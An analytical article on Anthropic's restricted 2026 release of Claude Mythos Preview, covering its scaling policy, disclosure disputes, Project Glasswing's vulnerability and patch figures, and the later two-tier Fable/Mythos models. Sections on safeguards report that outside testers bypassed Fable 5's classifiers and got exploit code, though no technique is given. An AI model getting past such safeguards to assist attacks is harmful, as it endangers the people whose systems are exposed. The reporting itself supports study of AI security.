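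But SB 53 did not order Anthropic to withhold the model. In its endorsement of the bill, Anthropic listed the main duties as publishing a framework and risk summaries, reporting serious incidents within 15 days, protecting whistleblowers, and keeping published commitments or paying a penalty. The law therefore mostly holds developers to their own promises. It is less clear whether the promises in the California framework would have allowed a general release of Mythos Preview. The footnote rules out only the RSP as the source of the decision, and the card's account of it does not mention the framework.

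### Judgement without a rule

thezvi drew two conclusions from all this. He found it alarming that the new RSP had not picked up the danger, and somewhat reassuring that Anthropic held the model back anyway. For him it comes down to trust, because a company that wants to do the sensible thing will do it without an order, and a written policy won't restrain one that doesn't.

Anthropic's description of its policy partly supports the reassuring reading. On 2 April, five days before the announcement, it issued version 3.1 of the RSP. In the change log, Anthropic (2026) said it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the RSP did not require it, as had been true under version 3.0. No policy can list every danger in advance. A cyber threshold would also have been hard to set, since most good coding models help with hacking to some degree, and a threshold set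 too low would keep useful tools from defenders.

But the same freedom would have let Anthropic sell the model without violating anything written in the RSP. Anthropic's restraint in April is evidence about the people in charge at the time and the pressures they were under, but a much weaker guide to what the company would do if a competitor were ahead of it.

The missing threshold has also become harder to excuse. thezvi, who had already worried about the omission, called it "kind of wild" because Anthropic knew about Mythos when it issued version 3.0. That may be slightly unfair, because the system card does not date the cyber findings, and Anthropic may not have known in February how well the model could hack. It certainly knew by the summer, yet its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, still has no cyber threshold. *Making sense of the misalignment risk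 model* summarises the company's next Risk Report, which covers its models up to 15 July and does not include hacking among its three dangers.

Anthropic says it wants to keep the RSP focused on the worst catastrophes and deal with other obligations in separate documents. That is reasonable, but it means Anthropic's best-known policy does not cover the danger that led it to restrict Mythos Preview. In version 3.4, Anthropic goes slightly further than in earlier versions by promising that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy does not cover, but this commits it only to considering a pause.

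Anthropic's decision to restrict the model was cautious, but the RSP had little to do with it. On balance, the more worrying reading matters more to anyone who wants to rely on the policy.

### The charge of late disclosure

The RSP did require Anthropic to publish its analysis of a model like this, and some readers think the company was late. The most detailed criticism is *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk. It concerns two deadlines in version 3.0 of the RSP, one for publicly deployed models and one for models Anthropic uses only internally.

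The post's stronger argument is that Anthropic should have published its risk discussion when it gave the model to its launch partners. Anthropic published the discussion on 7 April, and in the system card it cited the rule on public deployment as the reason. That suggests it regarded a release to selected organisations as public. But the launch partners, which included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, had received the model weeks earlier. If giving it to some 40 more organisations counted as public deployment, the post argues, so did giving it to the launch partners. These companies' software runs on a large share of the world's computers, so a model that misbehaved there could have done enormous damage.

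One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that an ordinary member of the public can use the model, which has never been true of Mythos Preview. On that reading, no deadline applied to Anthropic, and the passage in the card may be left over from an earlier draft or plan. Another commenter dismissed this defence, saying that Anthropic keeps making commitments that sound firm and then retreats to a narrower reading when somebody holds it to them.

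The second deadline is less clear. Anthropic had 30 days to publish after "determining" that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. If it had made that determination on 24 February, the deadline would have fallen around 25 March, about two weeks before it published. But version 3.0 does not set a date by which Anthropic has to make the determination, so the company could put it off indefinitely. It is also unclear whether the model qualified. In the Alignment Risk Update, a fuller discussion published alongside the card, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", which may or may not mean a significant increase. The post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6, which judged against Anthropic, but the author disagreed with it and left the question open.

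The timing on 24 February also attracted suspicion. *joanv's shortform* asks for clarity on why the new RSP and the internal release fell on the same day. Anthropic appears to have published its first Risk Report that day too, and one participant in the thread asked whether it should have covered Mythos Preview. Another pointed out that a company trying to keep the model out of the report could have waited until the 25th. That is a good objection, and coincidence or ordinary planning seems more likely than a scheme.

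Anthropic does not appear to have responded publicly to the accusation. It has admitted small lapses before. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and said it needed to get better at tracking its own compliance. Anthropic has rewritten the rule on these publications since April, but the rule in version 3.4 still does not define a public deployment, and the 30 days still start whenever Anthropic makes its determination.

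The charge about the launch partners is probably right, given how Anthropic applied the rule in April. The delay of a few weeks did little visible harm, and the post's author didn't think the details mattered much for humanity's survival. But the author was bothered that a company that expects to make very hard safety decisions under time pressure had trouble with an easy one.

### The dispute over motive

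Anthropic says it restricted the model for security reasons. A restricted release gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers find them. Nearly all the flaws Anthropic had found with the model were still unpatched, so attackers could have used it to find the same ones if Anthropic had sold it to the general public.

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said that Anthropic has a history of scare tactics but that this threat was real. Sacks has long been one of the company's harshest critics, so his agreement counts for more than a supporter's would, but it doesn't settle why Anthropic restricted the model.

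Critics say that Anthropic got more publicity from calling its model too dangerous to sell than it could have got from any advertisement. Wiblin (2026), in the 80,000 Hours episode *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, argues in reply that Anthropic was losing billions in revenue by not releasing the model. thezvi adds that the world's largest technology and security companies had agreed to take part, and that a bluff would quickly have backfired once they tried the model.

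thezvi's argument works well against the idea that Anthropic invented the danger. It works less well against the idea that Anthropic exaggerated a real one, because partners who get early access to a useful tool have little reason to complain about the marketing. As for the lost revenue, Anthropic gave up only the sales that it could have supplied. A company may also hold back a large model because it lacks the computing power to serve every customer, and in that case a restricted release costs it much less than it seems to.

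People who suspect a stunt can point to GPT-2. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and published the full one that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-wrote the paper on the model. GPT-2 now looks harmless, but thezvi considers the caution reasonable at the time because OpenAI did not know what the model could do. Anthropic had much more specific grounds for caution in 2026, since it had watched its model build working exploits.

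Anthropic's internal records would be the best evidence for deciding between these explanations. If the company was preparing a general release and dropped it after the cyber tests, that would strongly support the security motive. The system card offers weak evidence that a general release was planned, since it includes the usual tests of everyday conversation even though Anthropic calls them less relevant to a restricted model. If the company had planned a limited launch before it saw the cyber results, publicity or a shortage of computing power would become more plausible as the motive. Its forecasts of demand and available chips for the spring would help distinguish between those two.

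Anthropic's later behaviour is also useful evidence, but it is harder to interpret. A company worried about security should widen access once it has working safeguards, and a company short of chips should do so once it has more. When Anthropic later released a more capable successor for general use, it added safeguards that block cybersecurity tasks, as a company worried about security would. But the release also brought in revenue, so it fits the other explanations too.

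## Who was given the model, and what did they find and fix?

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026 and said in June that about 150 more would get it. Within weeks, the first group had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in its own software, but there is no public count of how many it fixed. More is known about fixes to open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned that software itself, and by November it knew of patches for about one in eight of the flaws it had reported to maintainers.

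### The partners and their terms

The launch partners in Project Glasswing included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. This selection is sensible if the aim is to protect many people while letting few use the model. When Microsoft or Cisco fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update benefits, including those who would never have qualified for Mythos Preview.

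The partners agreed to use the model for defensive security work. Anthropic expected this to include searching their own systems for vulnerabilities and penetration testing (authorised test attacks), according to a description quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. So the terms mainly limit whose systems a partner may attack and hardly limit what the model does. Anthropic's monitors don't block suspicious requests from partners, so preventing misuse depends largely on whether Anthropic picked trustworthy organisations and whether those organisations control which employees can use the model.

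On top of the credits for running the model, worth up to $100 million, Anthropic committed $4 million in donations. TechInformed reports that $2.5 million was for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security initiatives, and $1.5 million was for the Apache Software Foundation. The 25-to-1 ratio of credits to donations looks lopsided in hindsight, because fixing flaws turned out to be much slower than finding them, and volunteers can't use credits to pay people to help. In August, The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic was putting $35 million, also in credits, into a Defender Advantage Fund for patching and strengthening open-source software.

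Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced the 150 new partners. They came from more than 15 countries and from industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on that organisation alone could affect more than 100 million people. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, applies the 100 million figure to an attack on all the partners together, which makes the selection criteria look far less strict than they were.

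Anthropic declined to name the new partners. A few have identified themselves, including the data-management company Rubrik and the telecoms company BT. Computer Weekly's *BT looks to strengthen network defences with Project Glasswing* (2026) describes BT as the first UK company to confirm that it had joined. Without a full list, outsiders can't tell how consistently Anthropic applied its 100-million estimate. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that by early October Anthropic had merged Project Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, a scheme for vetted security professionals, into three tiers of access.

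### How a flaw gets from the model to a patch

Anthropic uses coordinated disclosure for flaws in open-source software, reporting each one privately to the maintainers and withholding the details from the public to give them time to fix it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, describes the usual steps. A reviewer reproduces the flaw and reassesses its severity. If the flaw is real, Anthropic checks whether a fix already exists and sends the maintainers a detailed report.

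Under the policy that applied throughout 2026, Anthropic normally publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. The deadline puts some pressure on maintainers who might otherwise leave a flaw unfixed for years. The wait after a patch gives users time to install it, because they remain exposed until they do.

Outside firms did most of the reviewing. Anthropic wrote in May that one of six independent security firms had assessed each flaw, "or in a small number of cases" Anthropic itself, but it did not say how many. Its November dashboard credits the reviews to outside firms alone, which is slightly inaccurate if the total still includes the flaws Anthropic reviewed itself. Anthropic also engaged the firms, so they are not disinterested.

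### The May figures

The 22 May update contains two separate counts. One covers the partners' own software, where they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four ratings. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic published no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws had been checked or fixed, so outsiders can't calculate the partners' success rate.

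The other count comes from Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious (high or critical). The table shows what happened to those 6,202, where figures are available.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, May 2026 | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 6,202 | |
| Reviewed by a person | 1,752 | 28% |
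| Valid | 1,587 | 91% |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 | 69% |
| Disclosed to maintainers | about 530 | not comparable |
| Patched | 75 | 14% |

The 28% reflects how fast people could work, not the quality of the other 4,450 flaws, which nobody had reviewed yet. The next two percentages do measure quality. Mythos Preview was usually right that a flaw existed, but it often overrated its severity. Reviewers found that 493 of the flaws it had called serious were real but less severe.

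That is a worse result than in April, when reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 reports. The May sample included only flaws the model had called serious, so it shows where the model overestimated severity but misses where it underestimated it. Still, the May sample is about nine times larger and is probably a better guide to how far a maintainer should trust a "critical" rating in one of these reports.

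Anthropic projected from these rates that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The figure applies the share of reviewed flaws that proved serious, 62.4%, to all 6,202. It holds only if the reviewed flaws were typical of the rest, and they may not have been, because Anthropic says it puts the more severe ones first.

The 530 flaws Anthropic disclosed include some it had not reviewed. Some maintainers had asked for raw findings, so it sent them 1,129 unreviewed reports, 175 of which the model rated as serious. The remaining 355 disclosed flaws are about a third of the 1,094 confirmed ones. That share is approximate, because Anthropic listed another 827 confirmed flaws that were still waiting for disclosure, and 355 plus 827 is 88 more than 1,094. Anthropic must have counted severity somewhat differently in the two places.

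The last row is comparable again because Anthropic wrote that the 75 patches were for flaws among the 530. Anthropic's dashboard, launched at the same time, covers flaws of every severity and showed 1,596 disclosed in 281 projects, with 97 (6%) patched. The two patch counts don't conflict, because the 75 covers only serious flaws.

### The November figures

By 2 November the open-source total had grown to 37,966 candidates. It includes candidates found by other Claude models, so it no longer measures what Mythos Preview alone found. By then Anthropic had replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 for its partners.

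Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates, or 17%, and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 flaws to maintainers after this review. It had sent another 3,225, nearly two-thirds of the 5,087 total, without an outside check, and warns that these may include false alarms. Maintainers had answered 3,635 reports and patched 629 flaws, or 12% of those reported.

Twelve percent is double the rate in May, but still low after half a year. Unanswered reports explain only part of this, since maintainers had responded to at least 3,000 reports that still had no known fix. Some presumably replied that the flaw wasn't real or wasn't worth fixing, and others probably had a long queue. In May, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

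VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity reads the same data much more harshly. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, another 4,866 reported to maintainers and 193 that Anthropic had yet to report. By his count, maintainers have fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German comparison of VulnCheck's review with Anthropic's dashboard, explains most of the gap. The dashboard's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw with a released fix. VulnCheck counted only the ledger entries marked "fixed", and only 217 of the 629 are marked that way. The larger number is the better measure of repairs, although it depends on Anthropic's own tracking. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its review with an advertisement, which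 may explain the review's tone but doesn't make its numbers wrong.

Poireault also says the 217 fixes are less than 0.5% of all 37,966 candidates. The figure is closer to 0.6%, and the comparison isn't very useful, since maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about.

VulnCheck also seems to have misread the ledger's duplicates, which rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, but VulnCheck took the increase as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. The increase shows that Anthropic had counted many flaws twice and had reported some of them to maintainers more than once, which wastes overworked volunteers' time. Anthropic stopped including duplicates in its totals in November, so some totals were lower than in October.

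VulnCheck has a stronger case when it questions Anthropic's 94.2% "true positive rate". The rate covers only the 6,376 findings that firms reviewed, and findings count as valid even if somebody had already reported the flaw or the maintainers don't intend to fix it. Anthropic defines the term openly and says the number of patches is a more reliable sign of impact.

Unreviewed reports can be much worse. On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which scans open-source projects for free if their maintainers sign up. Anthropic said it lacked the people to check its findings, and the service lets maintainers check them themselves. Curl's maintainers, who had found little of value in an earlier Mythos Preview scan, received 45 reports. According to VulnCheck, they had published 34 of these by November,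 of which they had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and still had nine to assess.

Curl is an unusually well-checked program, so most projects would probably get a better yield. The 94.2% rate is for reports that a firm had reviewed, so the curl result is consistent with it and shows how much the firms' review contributed. Claude's severity ratings need review too. Cornelißen mentions an analysis, cited by VulnCheck, in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%.

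VulnCheck also counted 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue, and found that attackers had exploited only two. Garrity offers this as evidence that the flaws aren't dangerous. It's ambiguous at best, because coordinated disclosure is meant to get flaws fixed before anyone attacks them. Even if the flaws were dangerous, a program that worked perfectly would leave none of them exploited.

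These figures exclude what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products, which could be most of what Project Glasswing achieved. Companies seem to fix code faster when they own it. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool called Claude Security, customers used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, and Anthropic attributed the speed largely to customers not having to wait for volunteers. The partners' fix rate is therefore probably well above 12%, but there are no totals to confirm it.

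Three days after Graham testified in New York, Anthropic (2026) announced a wider security programme and wrote of Project Glasswing that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### Schneier's complaint about the missing details

In a June post on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier discussed these numbers and objected to Anthropic's secrecy about the details. He was glad the model was finding flaws, some of them dangerous, but thought it "weird" that almost none had a patch.

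Schneier was right about the patch count, but people often compared it with the wrong number. One commenter under the post compared 75 patches with 23,019 findings, a total that mixes serious flaws with minor ones and includes thousands that no maintainer had heard of. Part of what looked suspicious to Schneier may just be that Anthropic's counts for different stages can't be compared directly.

Anthropic had already answered both complaints in its May update. It said the number of patches was low because most reports were still early in their 90-day window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people doing the fixing already had too much work. It said it withheld details because publishing a flaw before users have the fix would help attackers.

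The 90-day explanation was reasonable in May but unconvincing by November. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, about 60% of them would still have had no known fix more than five months later. Some of those reports were false alarms or duplicates that needed no patch, so the true share of unfixed flaws is lower. Still, time alone wasn't the main obstacle, and the shortage of people looks like the best of the three explanations.

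There is a strong argument for keeping an individual flaw secret until it is fixed. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. Publishing that before the patch would have been reckless. But Anthropic could have said how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws were confirmed and fixed, or how many reviews it did itself, without telling an attacker anything useful, so Schneier's objection holds for those totals.

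Anthropic has also been slow to publish findings after its own deadline passed. In June, Garrity counted ten undisclosed findings already past the 90-day mark and 168 more that would soon reach it. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged that some serious flaws were past the deadline and still secret. Anthropic gave the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days, after which it would publish. The policy has always allowed exceptions, so the delays may not break any rule, but a deadline puts little pressure on anyone if nothing happens when it passes.

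For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will cut the 90-day window to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. It says the longer window was based on the assumption that two people were unlikely to find the same bug independently, which is no longer true now that several models can search for it. This weakens its earlier reply to Schneier. If an attacker's model can find the same flaw, secrecy mostly keeps it from users, who could otherwise have switched off the affected feature or watched for intrusions.

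The shorter window could also make many flaws public with no fix available, because most reported flaws have no known patch. In May, serious flaws that were patched took two weeks on average, which is within the 30 days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if maintainers are making progress, and the company says it will agree on a longer schedule for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

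### Organisations left out, and the right to warn them

A small hospital or a rural water company was unlikely to meet a criterion based on harm to 100 million people. Anthropic responds that such organisations benefit when their suppliers fix shared software. But those fixes help only if the organisations install them, and they don't cover software the organisations wrote themselves or products whose makers also weren't given the model.

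The original terms made this worse, because partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to Dario Amodei asking Anthropic to cancel the part of its non-disclosure agreement that stopped partners from sharing what they found with other trusted organisations. His office reproduced the letter in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). He gave the example of a large utility or hospital that uses Mythos Preview to find a flaw in software that smaller ones also run. As he understood the agreement, the large one could not warn the others. He accepted some vetting of who receives such warnings, and he asked OpenAI and other developers to allow the same kind of sharing.

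Anthropic changed the terms in May. Partners may now say they belong to Project Glasswing and may share findings, tools and code at their own discretion, according to Quartz (2026). *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) lists security teams at other companies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public among the permitted recipients. Partners still have to follow responsible-disclosure norms, so they can't simply post an unfixed flaw online.

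Gottheimer presented the change as a response to his letter, and the timing fits. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had also been pressing for it in private, since the programme excluded most of them. Anthropic says that the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality at first and that it adapted the agreements as the programme matured, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*.

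That account is believable, since no bank wants a competitor to talk about flaws in its systems. But a rule against revealing other partners' flaws would provide that protection without stopping a partner from warning a smaller bank about a product they both use. Anthropic wrote the agreements, and the original terms look more like an overly broad contract than a considered security measure. It deserves some credit for fixing them within about six weeks of the launch.

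Tolomia reports that large American banks shared findings with community and regional banks that had no access to the model. These warnings are less useful than access to the model, because they cover only flaws that a partner happened to look for in software both organisations use. They also reach only the organisations a partner chooses to tell, and a small utility with no security staff may not be able to act on them.

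When Anthropic announced in June that it was expanding the programme to about 200 partners, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. But neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer yet had the safeguards needed for a general release.

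## What did Anthropic do with the models that followed?

Since June 2026, Anthropic has released each new model of this class in two versions. Anyone can use the version with safeguards against hacking and biological misuse, but only users Anthropic has vetted can use the version with some of those safeguards lifted. The decision Logan Graham described in October was made in April and concerned one model, but Anthropic was still restricting that model's successors in much the same way.

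### One model under two names

On 9 June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and gave Claude Mythos 5 to the Project Glasswing partners as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. The two are the same trained model and differ only in their safeguards.

Fable 5's most important safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When a classifier detects a request in a blocked area, Anthropic's apps send the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tell the user. Developers who build software on Fable 5 get a refusal instead, unless they have set up a fallback.

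At the launch, Anthropic listed three blocked areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). The joint system card adds a fourth, the development of the most advanced AI models. The cybersecurity classifiers block exploit-building and the other stages of an attack. They also block work that could be used for either attack or defence, which in June included looking for vulnerabilities.

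According to the card, Fable 5 with the classifiers on is about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8, which is far behind Mythos 5. In the Firefox test from April, Mythos 5 built a working exploit in 88% of its attempts, more often than Mythos Preview had, while Opus 4.8 did so in 9%. So when the classifiers work, they remove most of the ability that worried Anthropic in April. They triggered in 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs, though on average only after 27 turns.

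Mythos 5 was not clearly more dangerous than Mythos Preview, the model it replaced. Britain's AI Security Institute tested early versions and found them similar to Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 did as well on the simulated company network but never completed the industrial site, which Mythos Preview had sometimes completed. The institute also tried a new company network that had some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine, but again had nobody actively defending it. No model completed it, although the best attempts reached step 21 of 23.

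The June safeguards also cover biological weapons, which had little to do with the April decision. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create new biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". One reason was an exercise in protecting crops from disease, in which Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using AI. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a specialist. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that the model can make up for some missing expertise.

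A model called "Mythos" can still have some safeguards on. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for the Glasswing partners. For a small group of biology researchers, it planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

As in April, Anthropic appears to have gone further than its own rules required. Its compliance framework, which covers its duties under California's law, has two tiers of cyber risk. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower tier, for models that still need human input to complete large operations, and wrote that it had "chosen" to add the extra safeguards. Since Mythos Preview scored slightly lower than Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's tests, the framework probably wouldn't have required Anthropic to withhold it.

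### The cost to legitimate users

Anthropic reported at the launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes people who never ask about security or biology, so it is a poor guide to how often the safeguards triggered for the users most affected. In June, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, even harmless ones. Anthropic also recommended Opus 4.8, with access through its Cyber Verification Program, for security work that could serve attack or defence, so a small company testing its own systems had to use a weaker model.

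Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large after two months suggests that Anthropic itself considered most of what the first version blocked harmless.

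### How well the safeguards hold

In the system card, Anthropic calls breaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards that open up a wide range of dangerous tasks at once. It thinks nobody can rule these out completely, so it aims to make them slow and expensive to develop, so that it can catch an attacker before the damage spreads. To help with this, it keeps 30 days of data from everyone who uses these models, including business customers.

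Anthropic's launch announcement said that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreak. According to the system card, that testing took place in a public contest on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not on Fable 5 itself. The private contest on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none successful, but it was short and open only to verified participants. Anthropic acknowledges these limits in the card, but someone who read only the announcement would think the evidence was stronger than it is.

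The AI Security Institute's results were less reassuring. Its testers got Fable 5 to answer individual questions about attacks within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model, and it warned against using the time taken to judge the strength of the safeguards.

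Bruce Schneier's essay *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, June 2026) argued that there is no foolproof way to stop people from using AI models for harmful tasks. Anthropic agrees that jailbreaks can't be ruled out, so the disagreement is about how useful imperfect protection is. It helps a good deal if a bypass takes experts days and exposes only part of what the model can do, but it would help very little if one person could find a universal jailbreak and post it online.

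### The US government's June order

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models were unaffected. The order therefore covered Mythos Preview's successor but apparently not Mythos Preview.

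The Commerce Department issued the order under national security export controls, according to Fortune (2026). Governments normally use such controls to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known case of the United States using these powers in this way. Anthropic's statement refers only to "national security authorities" and does not name a statute. Anthropic also says the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern.

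The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several vulnerabilities. In one case, it also produced code that exploited the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic repeated the work with other models, that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, but its claims are specific enough for the government or Amazon to dispute.

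The order didn't fit the problem well. If the safeguards on Fable 5 were faulty, Americans could misuse the model as easily as foreigners. The Amazon report also gave no obvious reason to cut off Mythos 5, because its users already had the cyber safeguards lifted. Officials may have had a separate worry about foreign partners using Mythos 5, but Anthropic mentions none in its account of the letter.

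Katie Moussouris, a security expert, argued that the controls harmed American cyber defence. In Willison's (2026) account of her argument, the behaviour in the Amazon report was ordinary bug-fixing, and security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. Banning this behaviour would take a useful tool from defenders but hinder attackers little, because they could use other models. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners, who were supposed to be using it to protect critical software.

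Anthropic also objected to the process. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent procedure set out in law and based on technical facts. It warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. Officials had some reason for caution, since the model was three days old and outsiders had already found a gap. But an immediate ban based on nationality, with no written explanation of the danger, was a clumsy way to investigate.

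On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that this followed a Commerce Department review of the national security concerns. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

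Anthropic made concessions. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but causes more false alarms in routine coding. It promised government testers early access to major new models and their safeguards, and said it would tell officials about serious jailbreaks. It also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a jailbreak is. One criterion is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do. Going by Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would have scored very low on this criterion.

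The government also kept some influence over who received Mythos 5. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials to restore access for the rest of its American and foreign partners. In April, Anthropic had presented the choice of partners as its own.

### The September and November versions

Anthropic kept the two-part arrangement when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. But Anthropic changed which work the safeguards block. According to the models' system card, any Fable 5.1 user may look for vulnerabilities in source code, but the safeguards still block riskier work that could serve attack or defence.

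Anthropic also widened indirect access through Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code for flaws and suggest patches for people to review. Every business on the Claude Enterprise plan can use it without joining the vetted programmes. These customers benefit from the model's skill at finding flaws, but they can't freely direct the model as a Glasswing partner can.

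On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all users. Organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for security or biomedical research can apply through the Cyber or Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the same split in access. The table shows who could use each release, and its last row was still current in early December.

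| Release (2026) | Open to any customer | Open only to users Anthropic approves |
|---|---|---|
| April | None | Mythos Preview, for Glasswing partners |
| June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners and later some biology researchers |
| September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1, for vetted people and organisations |
| November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2, for organisations approved through either verification programme |

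The access described in the right-hand column has become easier to get. In June, Anthropic had no clear timeline for opening Mythos 5 to a broader group of vetted users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By November, organisations could apply instead of waiting for Anthropic to pick them, though Anthropic still decided which ones got access. When Graham spoke to the Council, Fable 5.1 had been on general sale for a month. A council member who heard only that Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview could easily have missed that the public was already using a newer model of the same class.

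### Gary Marcus's charge of inconsistency

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, has accused Anthropic of contradicting itself. In April it warned that a model was too dangerous for general release, and two months later it was selling one to the public.

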